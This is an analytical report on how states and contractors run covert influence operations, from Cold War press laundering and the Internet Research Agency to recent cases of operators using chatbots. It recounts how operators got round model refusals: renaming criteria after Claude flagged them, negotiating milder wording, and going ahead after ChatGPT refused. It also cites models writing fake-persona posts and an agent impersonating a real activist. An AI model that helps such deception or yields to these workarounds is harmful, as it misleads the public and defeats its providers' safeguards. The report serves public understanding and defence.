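# How states use language models to produce, localise and launder narratives

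## How did states spread disguised messages before chatbots?

Governments and their contractors now use language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write political messages, translate them for foreign audiences and hide where they come from. These aims and most of the methods are much older than the software. Soviet intelligence officers planted stories in foreign newspapers throughout the Cold War, and by 2014 a company in St Petersburg employed hundreds of people to pose as others online. Any claim about what chatbots have changed has to be compared with these earlier operations, which needed many people and often took years.

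A *state narrative* is an account of events that a government wants an audience to accept. It may be true, false or merely slanted. Governments push many narratives openly, through broadcasters and news agencies they own, or through state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts, curates or orders outlets to carry. A reader who knows that the Russian state owns Sputnik can discount what it publishes.

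An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Concealment is what defines it, so an operation can consist entirely of true statements. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses a similar definition for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It removes networks that use fake accounts to manipulate public debate, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic (Meta, 2023). Since platforms look for fake accounts, the public record probably over-represents operations that relied on them compared with those that worked through real newspapers and real people.

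*Narrative laundering* means passing a state narrative through intermediaries until its origin is no longer visible. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* applies the term to Russian military intelligence and describes an old technique updated for the internet. Someone places the story in an obscure outlet. Intermediaries repeat it, citing the first appearance or one another. Eventually an outlet that the target audience trusts picks it up, often in good faith. The intermediary may be a *persona*, an invented person credited with posts or articles, or a *front organisation*, a body such as a think tank or news site that looks independent but serves a hidden sponsor.

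### The AIDS story

The Soviet claim that the US military created AIDS went through this whole sequence, and historians can follow much of it in the archives. On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that took Soviet money, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, had produced the disease, and that similar work in Pakistan might carry it into India. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) links the Pakistani detail to an accusation made a year earlier, when the KGB-controlled Soviet journal *Literaturnaya Gazeta* said an American-run laboratory in Lahore was breeding disease-bearing mosquitoes, and the uproar forced the laboratory's director out of the country.

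Hardly anyone noticed the 1983 letter in the *Patriot* at the time, according to the Cold War history podcast Coming in From the Cold (2019), but others could now cite it. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent a telegram asking Bulgarian state security to help spread the story, citing "facts" already published in the Indian press. In October *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran the accusation for Soviet readers and cited the *Patriot*. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who published the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, treat it as the first archival proof of the campaign. KGB authorship of the earlier letter therefore remains a strong suspicion, based on the newspaper's known ties.

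The next intermediary, the Soviet-East German biologist Jakob Segal, had better credentials. He and his wife Lilli wrote a study arguing that AIDS was artificial, and delegates at the 1986 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare could read it in a brochure. An officer of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, hinted to Bulgarian colleagues that his service had helped photocopy and distribute it. Segal always maintained that he had started the research on his own initiative. The Wilson Center historians could not determine how far the Stasi steered him, because 90 per cent of its foreign branch's files disappeared in 1989 and 1990. This hardly mattered for the laundering, since readers in Harare saw a scientist's name either way. Other allied services played smaller roles. Selvage told Kramer, in *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*,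 that Bulgarian and especially Czechoslovak intelligence spread leaflets around US bases and encouraged stories in the local press of NATO countries.

Other outlets then picked up the story, which ran in 12 more countries by the end of 1985. In the United States, according to the magazine Out (2017), CBS News carried it, as did Black and gay newspapers, whose readers had good historical reasons to distrust the government. Kathleen Bailey, a US State Department official, wrote in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) that it had appeared in major newspapers of more than 50 countries by April 1987. She had an obvious interest in a high count, and the KGB, which boasted of wide circulation in a telegram to Sofia that year, also had reason to want one. Neither measured how many readers believed the story. The French edition of Sputnik was still citing Segal's thesis in 2018,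 although Russia's intelligence service had admitted the KGB's part in 1992.

The operation took almost four years, from the letter in Delhi to Bailey's count, and involved at least four intelligence services. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* cites expert testimony that the Soviet bloc's services ran over 10,000 disinformation operations during the Cold War, with about 15,000 people working on them at the peak.

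### The Internet Research Agency

Social media let operators reach an audience without going through a newspaper, provided the audience believed they were part of it. A *troll farm* is an organisation that pays people to run fake accounts and write posts under false identities. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) of St Petersburg, which registered as a company in 2013, is the one to which all later troll farms are compared. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large catering contracts from the Russian state, funded it through his firm Concord, which recorded the money as software support and moved it through about fourteen bank accounts. President Putin denied knowing about the trolls. The Senate committee found this false and concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported the agency's interference in the 2016 US election.

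The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes how the agency worked. Its claims are allegations, but interviews with former employees and leaked internal files match them closely. A management group oversaw departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. From April 2014 a separate department, at times called the "translator project", dealt only with the United States, and by July 2016 it had more than eighty staff. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays. In June 2014 two employees toured nine US states to gather material.

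Estimates of the total workforce vary. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists and inventors* (2018) reports that accounts leaked by hackers in 2014 showed about 500 employees and a budget of roughly $1 million a month. A journalist who investigated the agency in 2015 put the number at 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts in nearly forty rooms.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected several descriptions of the working day. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee who later spoke about the job, had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts per twelve-hour shift, or roughly one item every four minutes. Each morning she and her colleagues received "technical tasks", short briefs that gave a news line, some background and the conclusion a commenter should reach. The leaked files describe a different quota of fifty comments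 a day on news articles, six Facebook accounts with at least three posts each, and ten Twitter accounts with fifty tweets a day. Managers watched staff by closed-circuit television and fined those who missed their quotas or recycled old posts.

Trolls who wrote in English could earn more. An ordinary troll earned about 45,000 roubles a month, then about $700, while one in the English-language section could make 65,000, or about $1,000. Another former employee, Marat Mindiyarov, said that the Facebook department paid double. To join it, applicants had to pass a test of their English and their ability to comment on details of American politics.

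Much of what these people wrote was deliberately harmless. The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" posted Christian encouragement for days, then claimed on 1 November 2016 that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and returned to devotional posts the next day. The harmless posts built the persona and attracted followers, who then saw the political messages too. Most of the agency's posts therefore had no visible political purpose, which makes raw post counts a poor guide to what it was trying to do.

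Those counts are still large, at over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's pages between 2015 and 2017. That figure is an upper limit on exposure and includes people who scrolled past a single post. Whether any of the posts changed votes is a separate and disputed question. About 3.3 million users followed the pages, which is a better sign of interest. The agency did much worse on Reddit, where 662 of 944 suspect accounts had a score of zero, meaning other users had barely reacted to them.

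The most quoted budget figure, $1.25 million a month, covers all of Project Lakhta, the wider Concord-funded programme that also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and citizens of the European Union. The FBI agent David Holt (2018) stated in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* that the project's chief accountant recorded spending of about $12 million for 2016 and slightly more for 2017. The share that went on staff is unclear, but four hundred people at $700 to $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.4 million to $4.8 million a year. Facebook advertisements, which dominated early press coverage, cost about $100,000 over two years.

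### Spamouflage

It takes less work to post in bulk without inventing believable people. The extreme case is a *botnet*, which here means a set of social media accounts that software runs to post or amplify messages. Bots were already common in 2016. According to one estimate cited by the Senate committee, they produced about a fifth of Twitter's discussion of the US election, though the researchers could not tell who controlled the accounts.

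Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that researchers also call Dragonbridge, had human operators but worked in a similar way. *Meta pins Spamouflage influence campaign on Chinese law enforcement* (Paul, 2023) dates parts of it to 2018 and describes spurts of activity since. Its accounts praised China and its policies in Xinjiang, and attacked the United States, Western foreign policy, and journalists and researchers who criticised Beijing. Meta's investigators described operators in different parts of China who seemed to get both their internet access and their content from a central supplier (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). These operators apparently received the text itself, whereas IRA workers received a brief and had to turn it into something a Texan might write.

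In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign* (2023). In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023), Meta was the first to connect activity on more than 50 apps as a single operation and link it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. That wording does not identify a specific agency or an order from above.

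Spamouflage posted in great volume but without believable authors, and it found few readers. Ben Nimmo, who then led Meta's threat intelligence work, called it the largest and most prolific covert influence operation known in the world, "though unsuccessful", as quoted in DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China*. Meta's automatic systems had already caught many of the accounts, and its analysts told The Register that this had probably driven the operators towards smaller sites. Meta had an interest in describing the network as a failure that it had contained. But Reuters also called the campaign largely ineffectual, and Meta's interest does not easily explain the contrast with the IRA's millions of followers.

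### Alice Donovan and Peace Data

States kept laundering messages through the press after troll farms appeared. In late February 2016, someone calling herself Alice Donovan emailed CounterPunch, a left-leaning American opinion site, and introduced herself as a beginner freelance journalist. The FBI was already tracking her, according to *Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Donovan was an invented persona, and prosecutors later listed her among the "fictitious American persons" of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018). In June 2016, GRU officers used a Facebook account in her name to create the page for DCLeaks, a website that published emails they had stolen from Democratic Party staff and allies.

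Alice Donovan was only moderately successful as a journalist. In *Go Ask Alice* (2017), CounterPunch's editors recall that she sent them seven or eight submissions in 2016, about one a month, and that they ran only one, on cyberwarfare. Another four or five followed in 2017. The editors noticed nothing odd in her emails. Less selective sites also published her work. Talking Points Memo's *Kremlin Troll ‘Alice Donovan’ Reportedly Writing News As Recently As October* mentions Réseau International and Naval Brasil, and describes articles critical of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton.

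In *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine*, published by Transcend Media Service, CounterPunch's journalists report that they reviewed Donovan's articles and found she had copied parts of many of them. In the worst case, she took an entire piece on an American air strike in Syria from Sophie Mangal, whose version was published the day Donovan submitted hers. An intelligence service had evidently decided that copying English prose was easier than writing it, but a few quick searches exposed the plagiarism.

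Peace Data, which followed four years later, was an invented outlet that used real writers, whereas Donovan was an invented writer published in real outlets. It presented itself as an independent, non-profit news site in English and Arabic, and used AI-generated photographs for its editors. On 1 September 2020, more than twenty freelance journalists around the world discovered that they had been working for a Russian influence operation (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Facebook had acted on a tip from the FBI and linked the site to people previously involved with the IRA.

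The operation's social media presence was tiny. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) counted 13 Facebook accounts and two pages, all fairly new and used mainly to promote the website. Freelancers produced nearly everything of value. They received about $200 an article, according to Business Insider (2020), and wrote for a left-wing audience in the United States and Britain on subjects from Belarus to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* includes an email in which "Alice Schultz", one of the supposed managers, thanked a contributor and remarked how hard it was to believe that totalitarian countries "like China (or Russia)" were meddling in democracies.

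Five such articles cost as much as an English-language troll earned in a month in 2015. For that price, the operators got native English and the byline of a real person with a real career, which no persona could offer. But they also hired more than twenty outsiders, any of whom might have asked who owned the site.

### Where the labour went

None of the surviving budgets divides wages by task, so any ranking of costs has to be inferred from pay, hiring tests, fines and shortcuts. The cost of fluent writing is the clearest, since the IRA paid extra for English and tested for it. Bad writing also gave operations away. Secondary Infektion, a separate Russian operation, forged a letter about the World Anti-Doping Agency. Graphika's *Highlights* reports that an agency spokesman told researchers the letter's grammatical errors were a clue to the forgery.

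The agency's American department had the word "translator" in one of its names, but its staff also had the harder job of learning how Americans argue online, which meant studying tens of thousands of comments. They learned, for example, not to mention Russia, because Americans seldom bring it up. The KGB had dealt with the same problem by giving work to allied services and relying on local journalists, but this was slow and the KGB lost control of the wording.

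Keeping a persona consistent took daily effort for as long as it was in use. With six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts per worker, mistakes were likely. A Tumblr account called "4mysquad" posed as a young Black liberal, and one follower left when it began supporting Donald Trump. To prevent such mistakes, the IRA had staff review colleagues' posts for authenticity. Secondary Infektion instead dropped most of its lasting personas in mid-2016. Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas* does not establish why, but suggests that the audience may not have been worth the added risk of detection.

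IRA staff also compiled reports on likes, comments, reposts and audience growth, and the chief accountant sent Concord itemised budgets about once a month. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the person running the page "Secured Borders" for publishing too few attacks on Clinton, which means someone was counting them. Voters never saw this work, but a funder who cannot observe the audience directly has little else to judge the operation by. An operator whose pay depends on the numbers therefore has a strong reason to make them look good.

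### What a language model adds

All four tasks consist largely of reading and producing text, which is what a *language model* does. It learns from a very large body of text, its *training data*, to continue a passage one fragment at a time. A *chatbot* is a language model that people talk to. Claims that appear often in the training data, whoever wrote them, tend to reappear in the chatbot's answers. Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and base the answer on those pages, so a page published yesterday can shape what a user reads today.

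Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as writing posts for a network of fake accounts. These refusals work only when the purpose of a request is clear, and a propagandist's request to translate a paragraph or correct its grammar looks the same as a student's. The company still keeps records of what its users ask and receive. It has no such records for an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and run the model on their own machines. They can also retrain it until the refusals are gone.

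## Which parts of the work do operators now give to chatbots?

Operators now use chatbots for nearly every kind of desk work that the Internet Research Agency paid people to do. Chatbots produce their comments, articles, cartoons, campaign plans, staff contracts, software and reports to superiors. Most of the evidence comes from *provider records*, the prompts, outputs and account details that an AI company holds about the use of its models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish selected cases from these records after banning the accounts. Their reports describe what operators asked for in unusual detail, but include far less about what happened to the output.

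### Comments and articles

The simplest request is for a batch of short comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that were linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, and supplied it with content. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food". The main user wrote prompts in Russian and received sets of comments in English. One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of these accounts declared a connection with Rybar. Four Telegram channels posted comments from another batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two, so the same user had supplied both the remarks and the replies.

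Comments could also promote a particular article. The user gave ChatGPT one that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. It came from REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have tied to Rybar. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the resulting comments, each with a link to the article. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT account to the accounts that published it. Those accounts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, so this user may have been one of several suppliers.

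Under one of the IRA's quotas, a worker had roughly four minutes for each item, whereas a single instruction produced all seven tweets. Someone still had to write that instruction, which could take a lot of preparation, as a Kenyan case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. The operator asked Claude for exactly fifty tweets at a time, many of them praising Kenya's energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator had already chosen the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often supplied drafts as well. Claude made the tweets sound like spontaneous remarks by fifty people. It did the work of an IRA troll, following instructions that served the same purpose as the IRA's morning "technical task". The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands, and Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

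A single operator in rural Bangladesh also automated the prompting. One program repeatedly prompted Claude for fifteen headlines, three detailed fake stories and fifteen descriptions for an image generator, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube. The stories favoured the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them. The case is still relevant to states because it shows how few people this kind of output now requires.

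Longer articles seem to get closer supervision. In an operation OpenAI named "No Bell", a user probably based in Russia wrote commentary on African politics with ChatGPT, sometimes pasting in a manager's Russian-language instructions, including edits and detailed feedback on drafts. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user told ChatGPT was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Openly state-owned media use chatbots similarly. An employee of a Russian state outlet had Claude turn material from newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service into tickers, captions and voiceover scripts. Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece went on air.

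*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) has a baseline that these other cases lack. It compares what the pro-Russian website DCWeekly published before and after it began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics. The wider range is perhaps the more interesting result, since a small staff can copy more of what it already knows but has trouble sounding informed about unfamiliar subjects. The comparison cannot fully separate the model's effect from that of new money, new staff or a busier news season, but it uses published articles, which outsiders can count without help from an AI company.

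### Invented Americans

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, both probably in China, who wrote posts and made images for accounts on X. It calls the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that AI data centres were pushing up ordinary families' electricity bills.

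For one set of comic strips, the operators used a real regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available in future. They also had ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market. The accounts posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. This is an influence operation because the operators invented Americans to make the complaint about data centres, which many real Americans share and which may be partly correct.

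The same team addressed Chinese people living abroad, posing as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the United States. It also wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now living in America, to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, a real person would have delivered the criticism in good faith, as the freelancers at Peace Data did, but without being paid. The team also asked ChatGPT for insults about Li Ying, a dissident known to his followers as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

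The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and brief comments about American tariffs and the contest over AI, 5G and rare earths. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but left out Xi Jinping and China. They requested comments in bulk, with a short character limit and a colloquial tone, and some of the comments repeated anti-Jewish tropes. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The operators' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not say which institution employed them.

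### Running the accounts

Running fake accounts also involves a lot of clerical work. The Data Center Bandwagon team asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. It also used the chatbot to extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. None of these tasks is political, and a small business might ask for the same help with its customer accounts.

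A platform aimed at Malaysian voters combined such functions in one product. Anthropic traced it to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which sold access to it and had used Claude to build it. The software managed about a thousand fake X accounts and kept each one active for a while before use to make it look real. It also sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census and electoral data. Its dashboards counted the likes and views that the accounts generated for each politician. They also let customers set in advance how many artificial views each politician should receive, whereas the IRA reported such numbers to its funder afterwards. One request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account.

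Anthropic does not identify who paid for the Malaysian work. The company behind it sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that the company got one.

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to decide whether each of its personas, given its politics, would like, share, reply to or ignore a stranger's post. This judgment is harder to automate than scheduled posting, which botnets did long before chatbots. The business ran just over a hundred personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Claude also helped keep each persona's political alignment consistent, wrote its comments in a suitable language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

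The accounts mostly promoted moderate views and sought long-term contact with real users rather than viral posts. Anthropic considered the narratives consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm any state's involvement, so the operation's customers remain unknown.

The operation was also fairly small. At the IRA's sixteen accounts per worker, a hundred personas would have needed six or seven people, so the saving in wages was probably modest. It would matter more for a network the size of the Malaysian one, which would have needed about sixty people at the same ratio, because software that makes these choices for a hundred accounts can make them for a thousand without more staff.

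By 2026 some operators also let a model conduct conversations. Anthropic linked one such case to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operators used a shared AI agent, a language model that can use software and carry out a series of steps by itself. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to discuss politics live with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI.

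### Plans, contracts and sales documents

Operators write many documents that voters aren't meant to read, and some use chatbots to translate and edit them. Rybar's main ChatGPT user asked for an English translation of a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, paid publications in French-language media and an "investigative journalism" website about Africa. Another prompt asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, with local agents and large public events. The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests there. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, about a twentieth of what Project Lakhta's accountant recorded for 2016. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched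 these pitches, which may never have got beyond the sales stage.

Iranian institutions used Claude for more bureaucratic work. Anthropic attributed three accounts to people working within or for named state propaganda bodies, including the culture ministry's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization. They used Claude to produce campaign plans, doctrine manuals, persona systems and target databases. One set of documents, with official branding, contained a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad and plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed programme office. That is plausible for the paperwork, but producing manuals faster does not necessarily improve a ministry's campaigns.

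A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude for personnel work. The operator worked with Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote job descriptions, a staff scoring system and a three-strike dismissal procedure. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

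Claude refused this operator's most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to anonymous sources. In a similar case in Malaysia, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. The refusal changed the product in both cases, but not in the next one.

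### "Cyber special operations"

One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement, left the most detailed record of how the parts of such work connect. The user mainly asked the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against foreign targets and against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Under the six-part draft, operators would spread negative comments about her and attack her stance on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians in the names of invented foreign residents. They would stir up anger over the cost of living, with help from real Japanese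 internet users, and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would also direct resentment at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China, and post favourable accounts of conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the text. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out only Inner Mongolia, where the quarrel had started. In it, the user claimed that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont".

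OpenAI found that hashtag on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right contacts and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, other accounts posted the same memes under a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. Very few people saw the posts. The content did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the operators evidently made it another way. ChatGPT's refusal delayed them by two weeks at most and perhaps not at all. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead from the operators' request to tidy up a report, which looked far more innocent than their request for a plan.

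According to one of the user's reports, there were 300 operators in the user's province, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The operations supposedly used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms. According to a monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, an image-recognition system. They ran such models on their own machines to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, most of the sensitive work took place where no AI company keeps records, and operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

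Three hundred people would be a large staff for what is supposedly one province, since the whole Internet Research Agency had 400 or 500 employees by the usual estimates. So even by the user's own account, the models were helping a large workforce rather than replacing it.

Much of that workforce's activity had little to do with writing. The reports referred to over a hundred tactics. Some operators filed thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's account restricted, and others posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about their public statements, according to the reports. A security official described an attempt, never completed, to use forged US county court documents to persuade a platform to take an account down. Operators also claimed to have falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of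 America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023.

That hoax lends the user's account some credibility, and so does a website described in one of the prompts. The site was titled "pro-Japan exhibition hall" and published personal information about more than twenty dissidents. OpenAI had found a site with exactly that title in 2024 and tied it to Spamouflage, the network that Meta linked to individuals in Chinese law enforcement. For many of the other claims, the only evidence is the user's word.

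### GoLaxy

Leaked documents give a partial view of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that builds systems for this market and grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Vanderbilt University (2025) holds nearly 400 pages of the documents and has been releasing them in stages. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), an employee unhappy with wages and working conditions apparently leaked them.

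The documents promote a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which is supposed to follow political debates, identify targets, write suitable content and launch "rapid counterattacks". The company said it collected four million posts from X and 1.8 million WeChat articles a day to build profiles of individuals. It claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Record describes personas tailored to a single target, whereas earlier campaigns used broad types such as retirees in Florida.

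The files also describe actual campaigns. During the fight over Hong Kong's National Security Law in 2020, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread narratives that played down opposition. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters. It also used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies. The New York Times compared this to the methods of Russian troll farms. Former US officials told the paper they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

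Readers of the documents disagree about how much of this was automated. The Vanderbilt researchers who publicised them, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, called AI-driven propaganda "operational" and "sophisticated". Defense One (2025), citing the two researchers, reports that GoLaxy uses GoPro to spread content across social media. But The New York Times, which reviewed the same files, could not tell whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. GoLaxy denied building any bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. It removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it.

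The dates favour the more cautious reading, since most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the DeepSeek models that the company has since adopted. A firm describing its product to a government customer also has an incentive to present a plan as a finished system. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that GoLaxy was still experimenting with autonomous posting. It had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money.

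Ohlberg also places GoLaxy in a large industry that sells "public sentiment" services to Chinese police, courts, universities and hospitals, mostly for domestic use. A 2016 directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to public anger online, which created steady demand. A typical product, the "Army Dog" system, lets an administrator assign tasks to human commenters, hand out talking points, coordinate timing and track the results. Another vendor's product mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. These systems, which vendors call "smart", are largely tools for managing people. The Data Center Bandwagon team, with its provincial clients and work reports, seems to come from the same industry. Firms in this industry have few employees who write good English or Japanese, so they have more reason to buy a language model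 for foreign work than for domestic work.

### What the companies' evidence leaves out

Nobody can calculate from these reports how common any of the practices are. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had picked its examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. In its 2026 report, it described its cases as the most notable and novel ones, and said they were not typical misuse. The influence-as-a-service business let a chatbot choose which posts to like, but it could be one of hundreds that do this or almost the only one. An operator who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar would be a less interesting case study, but may be much more representative.

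Each company also sees only what operators do with its own models. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Gemini, Google's model, so OpenAI saw only part of the workflow. In the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI saw the plan and the report but not the production in between. Anthropic notes that it loses sight of an operation once the operation goes live. The reports probably over-represent careless operators and those who particularly want an American model, since operators in China and Iran have to use VPNs to get around the companies' restrictions. A team that runs DeepSeek on its own computers appears in the reports only if someone mentions it to ChatGPT. OpenAI found it ironic that the Chinese operators in the June 2026 case had used American AI to criticise American AI, and could not say why they had.

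Many of the most striking numbers come from people who were trying to sell something or please a superior. The figure of 300 operators comes from a report that the user wanted to make more presentable. The seller's own software counted the millions of views that the Malaysian dashboards showed for one official. OpenAI and Anthropic generally say when they cannot verify such claims, but others tend to drop the caveat when they repeat the number. The better-supported cases have a second source. For the radio station in Bangui, Anthropic began with a tip from All Eyes On Wagner researchers, who independently confirmed who was involved.

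The companies also have their own interests. Threat reports publicise their vigilance, and a refusal reflects well on a company that trains models to refuse. In June 2026 OpenAI was also writing about itself. A network of X accounts had claimed since late 2025 that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI called entirely false. OpenAI's models had not written those posts, but the company linked the network to "Tech and Tariffs" because it repeatedly amplified that campaign's accounts, and because accounts from both once quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other. The other campaign criticised the data centres that OpenAI's business depends on. The evidence of fake accounts looks sound, and OpenAI acknowledged that the debate about electricity prices was legitimate. But it also described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership,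 and it devoted a separate report to two campaigns even though it judged that hardly anyone had noticed them.

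## How do chatbots help fit a message to another country and language?

*Localisation* means fitting a message to a foreign audience. The Internet Research Agency paid extra for good English, but localisation takes more than that. An operator can work at three levels, by translating the words, adopting a local idiom and identity, or tying the message to a local grievance. Chatbots have made translation almost free and can often supply a passable local voice, but the grievance usually still comes from a person.

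### From translation to grievance

OpenAI found that Rybar's ChatGPT users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and got back text in Russian, English or Spanish. The Iranian institutions that used Claude for planning also had it rework government intelligence bulletins in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and hoped to reach twenty languages.

Operators also use chatbots to translate into their own language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a user who made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. The user also repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise the channels' activity in Russian. Such summaries let someone supervise a channel without reading its language well.

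Text needs more than correct grammar to sound local. According to Anthropic, a contractor with links to Russia used Claude to write up material from Telegram in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. The contractor also passed the output to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which presented Kremlin narratives as local commentary. A presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised the work, so a professional could catch anything that sounded wrong.

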